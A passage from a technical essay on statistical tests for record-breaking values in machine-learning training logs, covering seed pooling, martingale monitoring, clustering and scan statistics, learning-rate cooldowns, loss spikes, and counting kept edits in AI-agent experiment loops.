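Repeating a run with new seeds is the most direct way to get more records. The engineer marks the records in each run separately, then counts how many runs have a record at each position. This works even if the runs have different noise levels.

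Suppose there are five seeds with 40 checkpoints each. A single run would need eight records to be significant at the 5% level, nearly twice the expected 4.3. The five runs together should have 21.4 records, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and would need 29, or 5.8 per run. The pooled test can therefore detect a much smaller excess per run.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Runs can set records together for reasons unrelated to the seeds if they see the same data in the same order, or if the engineer compares them with the same slightly wrong curve. Cebrián and colleagues dealt with dependence in the Madrid data by keeping only 58 of the 365 calendar days, but few engineers have hundreds of seeds to choose from.

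Castillo-Mateo, Cebrián and Asín (2023), in *Statistical analysis of extreme and record-breaking daily maximum temperatures in peninsular Spain*, describe a permutation test that keeps every series. For training runs it would work like this:

1. Put the residuals in a table with one row per position and one column per seed.
2. Calculate the pooled record statistic.
3. Shuffle the rows, keeping each row intact, and calculate the statistic again.
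4. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
5. Take the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. This is the p-value.

Shuffling whole rows preserves any similarity between the seeds at the same position but destroys correlation between neighbouring positions. The test therefore requires residuals that have no trend and little autocorrelation under the null.

The pooled change-point test also assumes that the change comes at the same position in every run. This assumption suits a planned change to the data or the learning rate. If each network starts to learn something new at its own time, pooling makes the estimated date less precise, and the engineer should look at the runs separately.

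Running several separate tests requires a correction for the number of tests. The Spanish study tested 36 weather stations and used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results even if the tests are dependent. At the 5% level, 23 stations had an excess of record highs.

### Watching a run as it happens

All the p-values so far are for a log whose length the engineer fixed in advance. If the engineer repeats a 5% test after every evaluation and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%, because each test can produce one.

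In the same discussion as van Dantzig and Hemelrijk's comment, R. M. Sundrum suggested an early remedy, which was to count record highs and record lows to see whether one kind reaches a set number before the other reaches a smaller one. Under the i.i.d. null, each new extreme is equally likely to be a high or a low, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of seven record lows before the second record high, not counting the opening value, is therefore 9/256, or 3.5%, however often the engineer checks. But the rule always stops by the eighth extreme, which comes at position 256 on average and usually much earlier, so in most runs it will stop long before a late change could occur.

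Test martingales are more flexible. *Conformal testing* (2021) compares them to the capital of a gambler who tries to discredit the null. The gambler starts with 1 unit, never goes into debt and bets at odds that are fair if the null is true. Under the null, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An engineer who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most that chance of a false alarm over the entire run, even if they check after every evaluation.

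Record indicators are easy to bet on because they are independent and have known probabilities. Suppose the engineer decides in advance to bet, starting at position 501, that records are five times as common as expected by chance. Each record then multiplies the capital by 5, and each position t without a record multiplies it by (t − 5)/(t − 1), a small loss.

| Position of record | Capital just before | Capital just after |
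|---|---|---|
| 620 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 655 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| 700 | 6.6 | 33 |

In the invented log, the record at position 700 triggers the alarm, with 300 evaluations still to go. If the same bet had started at position 101, the capital would have shrunk to 0.0006 by position 619, too little to recover. The usual protection against a bad starting point is to divide the initial capital between several. The total is still a fair bet, and an equal split among ten starting points keeps at least a tenth of the winnings from the best one.

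Conformal test martingales apply the same idea to all the values. In the simplest version for a loss, the p-value of the t-th value is (r − u)/t, where r is its rank among the first t values, counting from the lowest, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. A record low has r = 1, so its p-value is below 1/t, but the second-lowest or third-lowest value also counts as evidence. If the series is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains that the gambler bets against this uniform distribution. For example, multiplying the capital by 0.5/√p is a fair bet, and the capital grows when low values become common. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends such methods for monitoring deployed learning systems, including for sudden changes.

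The gambler must bet using only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale that uses the full data and is fair under every exchangeable distribution can never change, so it cannot accumulate evidence. Discarding the raw values makes a useful bet possible.

Live monitoring also restricts how the engineer removes the trend. Refitting the curve after each evaluation would change the earlier residuals, and therefore the records the gambler has already bet on. The engineer should fit the curve before monitoring starts, preferably using earlier runs, and then leave it unchanged. Autocorrelation still has to be small, because otherwise a gambler can win by predicting that one low residual will follow another, even if the run has not changed.

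## Testing whether breakthroughs come in clusters

Records look clustered even when nothing has changed. In 1,000 attempts, chance alone produces an average of 5.2 records in the first 100 and 2.3 in the next 900. On a linear time axis, these records look like a burst of discoveries followed by stagnation.

Droughts also look longer than they typically are, because a long drought takes up more of the log than a short one, so an engineer who checks at a random moment is more likely to land in it. Late in a series, a typical record stands until the log has doubled in length. But formulas from Godrèche and Luck imply that the drought in progress at a random moment will typically last until the log is 5.4 times as long as when the drought began.

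Particle physicists have had similar trouble judging whether bumps in their data are significant. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) retells a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program called GAME. The program hid a real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one. An engineer can run the same test by hiding a plot of real records among plots simulated under the null hypothesis.

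### Gaps on a logarithmic axis

Plotting the logarithm of each record's position makes clusters easier to judge, because records that arise by chance are spread evenly on that scale. The gap between a record at position j and the next at position k is then ln(k/j). Under the i.i.d. null, these gaps are close to independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. About 37% of them should be longer than 1, and 5% longer than 3, which means the training log grew about twentyfold without a new record. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020) extracted the records from stationary time series and found that the gaps followed this distribution.

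Equivalently, the ratio j/k should be uniform between 0 and 1, and a ratio near 1 means a short gap. The table gives the gaps for the invented log of 1,000 residuals from the previous section.

| Record | Next record | Logarithmic gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 40 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 620 | 2.74 | 0.06 |
| 620 | 655 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
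| 655 | 700 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 700 | 790 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 790 | 910 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between the observed share of ratios below some value and the share a uniform distribution predicts. The largest difference here is at 0.87, with 56% of the ratios below that value instead of the predicted 87%. With only nine gaps, this difference of 31 percentage points has a p-value of about 28%. It would have to be 43 points to be significant at the 5% level.

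The gap test detects no clustering, although the change-point statistic K_T flagged the same log. The gap test ignores order, so four short gaps in a row count the same as four scattered through the log. Testing the records' positions on the logarithmic axis takes order into account. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) uses the fact that, given the number of events in a steady Poisson process, their positions are independent and uniform. Five of the nine records after the opening value lie in the last 7% of the axis, and the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the positions gives a p-value of about 2%.

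The exponential approximation is poor for the first few records because positions are whole numbers. After the opening value, the ratio cannot exceed 1/2, and the average logarithmic gap is 1.26 instead of 1. After a record at position 10, the average gap is 1.03. In *Discrete Time Rescaling Theorem*, Haslinger, Brown and Pipa (2010) found the same problem in recordings of nerve cells, where software divides time into short bins. They showed that a gap test can reject a correct model, and they corrected for this by either simulating the gaps or using a formula.

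For records, the engineer can make an exact correction by replacing the ratio j/k with a random number between j/k and j/(k − 1). For records at positions 1 and 2, the number lies between 0.5 and 1. These numbers are exactly uniform if the series continues until the next record arrives. A real log stops partway through its last gap, so the completed gaps are somewhat too short on average. Simulated logs of the same length account for both this bias and the discreteness of j/k.

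### When the loss is expected to fall

For a falling loss, the logarithmic axis is wrong because records should be more frequent than that axis implies. *The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis* (Brown, Barbieri and colleagues, 2001) provides a replacement, which it uses to test models of when nerve cells fire. The theorem is that if a model is right and we use the running total of its predicted event rate as the time axis, the gaps between events are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1.

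For records, the running total is the sum of the record rates under the trend-adjusted null. A gap g is the increase in this total from one record to the next, and 1 − e^(−g) should be uniform if the null holds. Under the i.i.d. null, the total grows almost exactly as ln n, so the gaps are nearly the same as those measured on the logarithmic axis.

Changing the axis can reverse a conclusion. In the invented training run whose loss followed a power law, suppose evaluations 18, 19 and 20 all set records. The chance of this is 1 in 6,840 under the i.i.d. null but 5.5% under the trend-adjusted null. Now suppose the second half of the run, evaluations 51 to 100, contains no records. The chance of this is 50% under the i.i.d. null but about 1% under the trend-adjusted null, where the expected number of records is 4.3. The lack of records is therefore good evidence that training has stalled or that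 the fitted curve is wrong.

He and Borovkov list results showing that the accumulated record rate gives the right long-run count in general, while the logarithm of the accumulated weights does so if the record rate shrinks towards zero. Both reduce to ln n when all the weights are equal, but if the weights double at every position, the logarithm grows by 0.69 per position although the record rate is only 0.5. The accumulated weights are still useful for the exact correction, where they replace the positions j, k and k − 1.

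### Choosing a window

Many claims of a cluster are about one stretch of a log. Suppose the second half of a log with 1,000 attempts contains two records. By the earlier calculation, two or more records would occur there by chance about 15% of the time, so these two are not evidence of a cluster.

The chances of zero, one and two records in positions 901 to 1,000 are 90%, 9.49% and 0.50%, which leaves a probability of about 0.00017 for three or more. This figure is valid only if the engineer chose that window before seeing the log.

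*Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) illustrates the problem using a hand of 13 cards that contains all four queens. The probability of such a hand is 0.26%, but four kings or four jacks would have been just as surprising. The probability of holding all four cards of at least one rank is about 3.4%, or 13 times as high.

Suppose the engineer would have been equally impressed if the three records had fallen within any 100 consecutive positions in the second half. The chance that at least one such window contains three or more records is about 0.5%, nearly 30 times the chance for the last 100 positions alone. Physicists call this ratio the trial factor. Grosso and colleagues report that it was about 100 for the ATLAS experiment's announcement of the Higgs boson. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a quick way to estimate the trial factor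 in particle searches. The method assumes that the test statistic varies in a particular way along the scan, so it does not carry over to record counts.

Small windows inflate significance the most. The chance of records at both position 800 and position 801 is 1 in 640,800, yet the chance of two consecutive records somewhere after position 100 is about 0.9%. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) explains that in a search over windows of every size, the smallest dominate because there are so many of them. A single threshold for all sizes therefore reduces the power to detect longer clusters, so the paper recommends a separate threshold for each size.

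A fair comparison uses windows with the same expected number of records, rather than the same number of positions. The chance of three or more records is 3.2% in positions 101 to 200, compared with 0.017% in the last 100 positions.

A scan statistic is the most extreme result among all the windows searched. An engineer can use one as follows:

1. Choose which windows to search, including the shortest and longest allowed and the earliest starting position.
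2. For each window, calculate the chance of at least as many records as it contains, and keep the smallest of these probabilities.
3. Simulate a log by drawing a record at each position with its probability under the null, then search all its windows in the same way.
4. Repeat the simulation thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated logs whose smallest probability is at least as small as the real one.

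*An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data* (2017), on detecting disease outbreaks, gives 999 as the typical number of simulations. The p-value is usually calculated by adding 1 to both the number of simulations at least as extreme as the real data and the total number of simulations. With 999 simulations, it therefore cannot fall below 0.1%, and a stronger claim needs more simulations. Failing to correct for the search can cause many more false alarms. Grosso and colleagues cite an example in which a line changes slope at an unknown point. A test that ignored the search for that point gave false alarms 20.8% of the time instead of 5%.

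The simulation must cover everything the engineer looked at. If the engineer looked at ten metrics, each simulated run needs all ten, with realistic correlations between them. Grosso and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a corrected p-value state how wide the search was, because a reader may have a wider search in mind.

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* offers an alternative that keeps the chosen window. The engineer holds the records at the two ends of the window fixed, scatters the others at random, and discards every simulated log in which the search would have picked a different window. The engineer then compares the number of records inside the actual window with the numbers in the remaining simulated logs. For records, the engineer has to do the scattering on the logarithmic or trend-adjusted axis.

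If the engineer can do more runs with new seeds, a simpler solution is to choose the window from the first run and test it on the new ones. The test then needs no correction, because the window was fixed in advance.

### What causes a real cluster

A significant result shows that the records don't fit the null, but several causes can produce the same cluster. To distinguish them, we need information about the attempts that did not set records and about how the attempts are related.

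A cluster of records may come from a change in the process, such as better training data or a stronger model proposing the experiments. If so, ordinary attempts should improve along with the best ones. The engineer can check this by comparing all the scores from before and after the suspected date, including the failures. This comparison is a better guide than the records, because even a permanent jump in quality produces only a few records.

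A cluster of records can also occur when someone finds a useful trick and the next few attempts copy it and adjust its settings. These records will share an ancestor in the code history, and attempts that don't use the trick should score no better than before. The engineer can check by removing the trick from the latest record holder and running it again. If most of the gain disappears, it is reasonable to count the whole family as one breakthrough, because the refinements aren't independent of the original trick.

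Batch submissions can also create clusters. If a team saves up 100 attempts and submits them on one day, any records among them will share a date. Analysts can identify these batches from submission times and team names. Numbering the attempts instead of using dates solves the problem only if the order within the batch is random. If three results in a batch beat the standing best, they make three records when listed from worst to best, but only one when listed from best to worst.

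The safest course is to treat the batch as one position, weighted by its number of attempts. After 900 single attempts, a batch of 100 has a 10% chance (100/1,000) of containing a new best. The trend-adjusted null uses the same weighting for a falling loss, so the rest of the test does not change.

### Several benchmarks, one model

The last common cause is a model that sets records on several benchmarks at once. Pooling benchmarks is attractive because each one has so few records. Erdil and Sevilla's machine-learning data contain 1,552 improvements across 435 benchmarks, an average of 3.6 each, with at most 13 on any one benchmark. Even with 13 gaps, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level only if the observed and expected cumulative distributions differ by at least about 36 percentage points at some point.

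According to the physics paper *Extremal noise events, intermittency and Log-Poisson statistics in non-equilibrium aging*, pooling p independent series makes records arrive p times as fast on the logarithmic axis. If ten independent benchmarks have 1,000 attempts each, the last 100 attempts on each should therefore together contain about 1.05 records, and ten or more would occur by chance about once in 6 million cases.

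But suppose the same 1,000 models took all ten tests, and the tests rank them identically. A model that sets a record on one test then sets a record on all ten, and the chance that at least one of the last 100 models does this is 10%. Ten records could therefore be very strong evidence or almost none, depending on how closely the benchmarks agree. Real benchmarks agree partially, so the strength of the evidence falls somewhere in between.

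If the scores of all the models are still available, the earlier permutation test for runs with different seeds also works here, with each model's ten scores kept together as one row. It shows how large a cluster can arise by chance because the benchmarks tend to agree.

If only the records were kept, the engineer can count record-setting models instead of records, so that a model with ten new bests counts once. Under the i.i.d. null, the probability that the model at position n sets at least one record is between 1/n, if all the benchmarks rank the models identically, and 10/n, if no model sets two records at once. The last 100 models should therefore include between 0.105 and 1.05 record setters on average. Models from one developer may share a training method, so one innovation can still be counted several times.

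## Reading the result in a single training run

A change-point test gives a position in the log, and the engineer then has to find out what happened there. The usual candidates are a drop in the learning rate, a loss spike, a change in the data, or a restart from an earlier checkpoint. Each leaves its own pattern of records, and public training logs and technical reports document examples of all four.

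### How a sudden drop restarts the count

Suppose a flat loss drops after position t₀ by so much that every later value lies below every earlier one. The earlier values can then no longer prevent a record. The loss k positions after t₀ is a record if it is the lowest of the k values since the drop, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of further records up to position T is therefore

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − t₀) = H_(T−t₀)

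With T = 1,000 and t₀ = 500, the expected number of records after the drop is 6.8, compared with H_1000 − H_500, or 0.69, without the drop. About half of the 6.8 records come in the first 17 positions after the drop, so the position of the burst shows quite closely when the change happened. The total is less reliable. Such logs have 13.6 records on average, but only about six in ten would reach the 13 required for significance at the 5% level with the plain count.

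After a smaller drop, the old values still affect how often new records occur. With Gumbel noise, a drop of one standard deviation gives each later value 3.6 times the weight of an earlier one, so the 500 earlier values count as much as 139 later ones.

| Drop after position 500, in standard deviations of the noise | Expected records in positions 501 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
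| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| so large that old and new values never overlap | 6.8 |

A drop of half a standard deviation adds 0.4 of a record, which nobody could tell from luck.

These figures apply to residuals, as long as the fitted curve does not follow the drop. A drop adds fewer records to a raw loss that is already falling, because the trend would have produced some of them anyway. If the loss falls by a tenth of the noise scale β at each evaluation, even a drop with no overlap adds only about 2.8 records.

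### Cooldowns and the plateaus before them

Many engineers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end, in a phase called the cooldown. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studies this phase in a 210-million-parameter language model. The cooldown began at step 26,400 and brought the learning rate to zero by step 33,000. Validation perplexity fell sharply during the cooldown, and its curve had much the same shape as the learning rate's. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so its records occur at the same steps as the loss's.

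The raw log of such a run has few records for a long time, then a burst at the end. The residuals show the same burst if the fitted curve ignores the learning rate.

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, gives figures for a much larger run. After the main training of its 375-billion-parameter model, the team raised the learning rate back to its peak, then lowered it to a tenth of the peak over 32,500 steps. The training loss averaged 0.81 over the first 100 steps and 0.65 over the last 100. If the loss fell evenly and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.012, about its size earlier in the run, reading the loss every 1,000 steps would give about 14 records, compared with 4 for a flat log.

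That stage also introduced new data and longer texts, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. *MiniLingua* (2025) reports a sharp drop in the loss during the last 10% of a 715,000-step run and attributes it to a larger share of high-quality text, but the learning rate was also falling to zero at the time. The experiments in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) kept the data unchanged during cooldowns that began after 80,000, 120,000 and 170,000 steps, and performance still improved considerably. An engineer can separate the two causes by repeating the cooldown from the same checkpoint with the old data.

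Repeated cooldowns produce repeated bursts of record lows. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, lowered the learning rate of its 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 of every 10,000 steps during the first 200,000 steps. Most record lows in such a log should fall near the end of a cycle, so a search for clusters could flag one cycle after another if it ignored the learning-rate schedule.

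The plateau before a cooldown can also be mistaken for a stall. In *Daedalus-150M* (2026), the loss hardly moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461 because the learning rate stayed at its peak. An observer thought training had stalled, but the schedule was working as planned, and nearly all the remaining improvement came during the cooldown. Even on a flat plateau with independent noise, there is a 50% chance that the second half (here more than 24,000 steps) contains no record. A short trial cooldown from a recent checkpoint is a better test of whether the model is still improving.

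A lack of records during a cooldown deserves more attention, because lowering the learning rate should produce many. When Marin lowered its 8B model's learning rate further, to a hundredth of the peak, the training loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer and removing weight decay did not help. The team found that the final layer's weights were growing out of control, and a small penalty on the size of that layer's outputs fixed the problem.

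### Spikes and droughts

A loss spike is a sharp, usually brief rise. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model from the K2 Team, defines one with a score:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The rolling median covers the latest 1% of the run. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the losses from that rolling median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A score above 5 counts as a spike. The score measures only upward deviations, so it complements a test based on record lows.

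*K2-Horizon* applies the same rule to its largest model. In the first 210,000 steps, half of the spikes that remained in the final run lasted four steps or fewer. One raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. An evaluation every 1,000 steps would usually miss spikes this short. A longer spike began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high when the team abandoned that attempt at step 84,547.

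No value inside a spike can be a record low, so the spike creates a drought of records. This hardly matters in a flat log, where a spike covering positions 501 to 550 removes only 0.1 records on average. A spike can remove more records on a falling curve. In the invented training run whose loss followed a power law, a spike covering evaluations 20 to 29 would remove nearly three. If the spike did no harm, the underlying loss would keep falling during it, so the first normal evaluation afterwards would have about a 91% chance of setting a record. The residuals don't get this higher chance after a spike, because the fitted curve already includes the fall.

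Spikes also set record highs, so a few bad steps may look like a general growth in spread unless the analyst marks the spikes before comparing record highs with record lows.

Some spikes do lasting harm. In Marin's 32B run, the loss did not return to its previous level after what Marin calls a "Bad Spike", which was small in absolute terms. A record test is poor at detecting this kind of change. If the residuals rise by one standard deviation halfway through a log, the second half has no record low 78% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing changes. Comparing the loss before and after the spike works better. *BioMatrix* (2026), which presents a model of biological sequences and structures, compares validation loss at checkpoints before and after each prominent spike and finds no meaningful difference.

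Marin eventually stopped the spikes by adding a normalisation step to the model's attention layers at step 80,000, after clipping large updates and switching optimizers had failed. The loss jumped and then, according to Marin's two accounts, recovered within 6.5 to 10 billion tokens, or about 200 to 300 steps. It settled slightly below its earlier level. This was a regime change, but its main effect was to remove upward spikes, which a count of record lows does not detect.

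### New data and poor shuffling

A change in the training data can move the loss even if the network is no better or worse. Training of the largest K2-Horizon model switched to a new data mixture after 210,000 steps. Training loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps on the old mixture and 1.10 over the first 100 on the new one. The loss fell to 1.01 after 50,000 more steps and to 0.98 by the end of that phase, 240,000 steps after the switch.

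At that point the average loss was still about eight standard deviations above its old level, assuming the noise had stayed the same size. The raw log would therefore go 240,000 steps without a new record, even though the loss on the new data was improving throughout. The team also discarded the optimizer's internal state at the switch and raised the learning rate again from near zero, which may explain part of the initial jump in loss.

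The opposite can happen when the new text is easier to predict. The loss drops at once, the count starts over, and the burst of records looks like a breakthrough. *K2-Horizon* warns that losses from phases with different data are not comparable, so each phase needs its own record count. The best way to compare phases is to use the same validation set throughout.

The training data can also change by accident. Near step 190,000, the training loss of Marin's 32B model shifted to a new level and stayed there. The data mixture had not changed, and validation loss remained stable. The team blamed its shuffling method, which moved the example at position x to position (a × x + b) modulo N, where N is the number of examples. With an unlucky choice of a, neighbouring batches can contain related text. The team went back to step 160,000, changed the shuffling method and some of the mathematics data,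 and the shift did not recur.

Duplicates can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to highly repetitive sequences, some just one token repeated. The team had sorted its data by a code calculated from each sequence, which put identical sequences next to each other.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

*K2-Horizon* describes an extreme case of a log that covers the same steps more than once. At around step 199,555, the loss rose from 0.9 to 18, and the software went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of the ten resumed attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within a few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes followed. The software then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, until the team went back to step 200,000.

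These repeats can create false records. Suppose an unusually easy mini-batch gives a record low, and the log contains forty attempts at that step. Their losses will be almost equal, with small random differences. If every order of the forty is equally likely, that mini-batch produces an average of H_40 records, or about 4.3.

The analysis should keep the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model. This choice favours attempts that avoided large spikes, but removing high losses has little effect on record lows. Abandoned attempts are still useful for studying stability. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon run, they contained 184 spikes, compared with 83 in the final chain.

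*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a run with a simpler overlap but a more serious problem, a change in how the loss was measured. A 120-billion-parameter model trained for 3,009 steps, but the last checkpoint was corrupted, so the next stage resumed from step 2,909. That stage used question-and-answer data and measured the loss only on the answers. The loss had reached about 2.40 before the change and averaged 1.78 at the released checkpoint. A combined log would show a large drop, at least partly because the loss was measured differently.

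The running best was also misleading within the second stage. The lowest single-step loss was 1.520, at step 5,059. The team released the checkpoint from step 5,161 and reported the average loss over the previous 100 steps, 1.78, because the low loss at one lucky step overstated the model's quality.

### Sudden changes inside the network

Sometimes the loss drops suddenly while the data and settings stay the same. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that came after it then will come next again. These heads form abruptly early in training, and at the same time the loss drops and the model becomes much better at using earlier parts of a text.

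Such an event may barely change the raw record count, because the loss falls so steeply early in training that nearly every evaluation is a record anyway. It is more likely to show up in the residuals.

Later researchers found similar drops when models learned grammar. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) cite work from 2024 in which one grammatical breakthrough depended on an earlier one. They argue that breakthroughs are common throughout training but that most are hidden in the average loss. If many skills appear suddenly at different times, their drops can add up to a smooth curve. A trend fitted to that curve will include the drops, so the residuals will look ordinary.

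Their method, called POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it divides each change in an example's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved:

1. At a series of checkpoints, find directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out those already chosen.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss by the distance the weights moved in that direction. Add a correction for curvature.
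3. Add up these changes over time. This gives one curve for each example and direction.
4. Within each direction, group examples whose curves change at similar times.

The first experiment trained a small network with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping individual output digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position, such as hundreds or tens, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. Digits involving a carry made up at most 51% of any such group, compared with up to 97% of a group found with POLCA. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

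The researchers date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a curve of pure noise has such a point, so the dates alone are weak evidence. The match between the groups and a recognisable skill is more convincing.

They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, for example, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. In some directions, the loss fell for one group while it rose for another, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average loss. Both models had only three layers, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so it is unclear how common hidden breakthroughs are in large models.

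A record test on the average loss would miss such events. Suppose a new skill lowers the loss by 1 on 0.5% of the validation tokens, so the average falls by 0.005. If the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected number of records in the second half of a 1,000-value log rises only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Large temporary changes can also fail to appear in the loss. During later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores on the MMLU-Pro and GSM8K benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint. The loss had no corresponding spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

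An engineer can recover some of this information by recording validation loss separately for several kinds of text. When the team behind Marin's 8B run doubled the length of each cooldown, the loss fell on Wikipedia and several web collections but rose on some social-media text. The team found that the loss rose there because some of the texts ended with a space, unlike the training data.

### What to check first

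| Pattern in the log | Innocent explanation to rule out first | Further evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of record lows while the learning rate falls | a planned cooldown | residuals from a curve that includes the schedule; a repeat of the cooldown on the old data |
| Long drought at a constant learning rate | a normal plateau before the cooldown | a short trial cooldown from a recent checkpoint |
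| Fewer records than expected during a cooldown | harder data, or a wrong fitted curve | loss on fixed validation data; the size of the weights in each layer |
| Upward jump, then a drought | new data or a higher learning rate | loss on fixed validation data before and after the jump |
| Sudden drop, then a burst of records | easier data, poor shuffling or a new way of calculating the loss | validation loss, runs with other seeds and losses for separate kinds of text |
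| Drought after a spike | chance, or a recovery still in progress | validation loss at checkpoints before and after the spike |
| Several nearly equal record lows at the same step | repeated attempts after a restart | the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model |
| A single very low loss | an easy mini-batch | the average of neighbouring losses; validation loss at that checkpoint |
| Ordinary record count, but a new ability | the average loss hides the change | losses on examples that need the ability, at several checkpoints |

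## Sequences of experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can run hundreds of short training experiments in a row, and the final scores form a series of their own. Each experiment trains a new network from scratch, so, unlike neighbouring losses within one run, its score inherits nothing from the previous network.

Most of these agents work in a keep-if-better loop, like the one in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. The agent first runs the original code to get a baseline loss, then tries one edit after another. If an edit brings the loss below the best so far, the agent keeps it and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous code.

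Every kept edit is a record. The log may contain a few more records than kept edits because the agent's instructions are to reject a small gain that makes the code ugly, according to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*.

### If no edit had any effect

If none of the edits makes any difference, the scores vary only because of the random seed and other accidents of training, so the i.i.d. null holds and the 1/n law applies. The agent would still keep about 4.2 edits on average in 100 experiments, and about 6.1 in 700. The number of kept edits is therefore a test of the hypothesis that the log is all noise.

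Karpathy's nanochat project trains small chat models. According to its *Leaderboard*, Karpathy trained a model seven times with the same command and scored each run on CORE, which combines 22 tests. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. In the order listed, the second and sixth runs each beat all the earlier ones. Counting the first run, that makes three records, compared with the 2.6 expected by chance. A keep-if-better loop would have logged the second and sixth runs as improvements, even though the code hadn't changed.

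Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, tested several changes to a small language model. One improved it by 0.3%, and the best improved it by only 2%. Thomas then trained seven more models to see whether noise could explain gains of that size. The random seed mattered quite a lot when it changed the starting weights, but little when it changed only the randomness during training.

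Autoresearch normally uses one fixed seed, which complicates the null hypothesis that scores are i.i.d. If an edit leaves the starting weights unchanged, its score shares the baseline's good or bad luck. Changing the size of the network draws new starting weights, so the score can differ more from the baseline's even if the new size is no better. Using a new seed for every experiment would bring the scores closer to i.i.d. but make small gains harder to see.

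### Karpathy's 700 experiments

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that in March 2026 Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. If each of the 20 was a new best when the agent found it, the count is more than three times the 6.1 expected by chance. The probability of 20 or more by chance is about 1 in 140,000 under the Poisson approximation and roughly 1 in 600,000 under the exact distribution.

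Some of the 20 changes may not have been running bests. The agent used a private version of autoresearch, according to nanochat, and no log appears to be public. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which paraphrases Karpathy's announcement, reports that about 20 changes lowered the validation loss and that their effects added up, but it does not give the order of the scores. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* gives a conflicting count, describing a chart from a larger autoresearch run with 276 experiments and 29 kept improvements. If that was an early stage of the same run, Karpathy must have chosen the 20 from a longer list of kept edits.

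In that case the real number of records was higher than 20, and it is even less plausible that everything was noise. But suppose the agent had compared every edit with one run of the original code instead of with the best score so far. If no edit worked, that run would be equally likely to take any rank among the 701 scores, so at least 20 edits would beat it 97% of the time. A total of 20 would then not be evidence against noise. Kahn describes the agent as improving one piece of code along a single path, which better fits comparing each edit with the best score so far.

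The strongest evidence that the agent's changes worked comes from a test outside its loop. The agent had tuned a 12-layer model, and Karpathy applied its 20 changes to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The new version's CORE score averaged 0.269 over five runs, well above the required 0.2565. The changes therefore helped together, though some may have contributed nothing.

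### The same test on other logs

Other autoresearch users and commentators have reported the numbers of experiments and kept edits. The chart in the public repository, which Tan reproduces, shows 83 experiments, 15 of them kept, the first being the baseline. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes a later session of 126 experiments, in which the agent kept 23, discarded 102, and had one crash. The New Guard, a small website, kept 7 of 33 experiments in a test on a consumer graphics card.

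The table leaves out the crash and assumes that the baseline is always one of the kept results. The probabilities for the three larger logs use the Poisson approximation, which overstates them.

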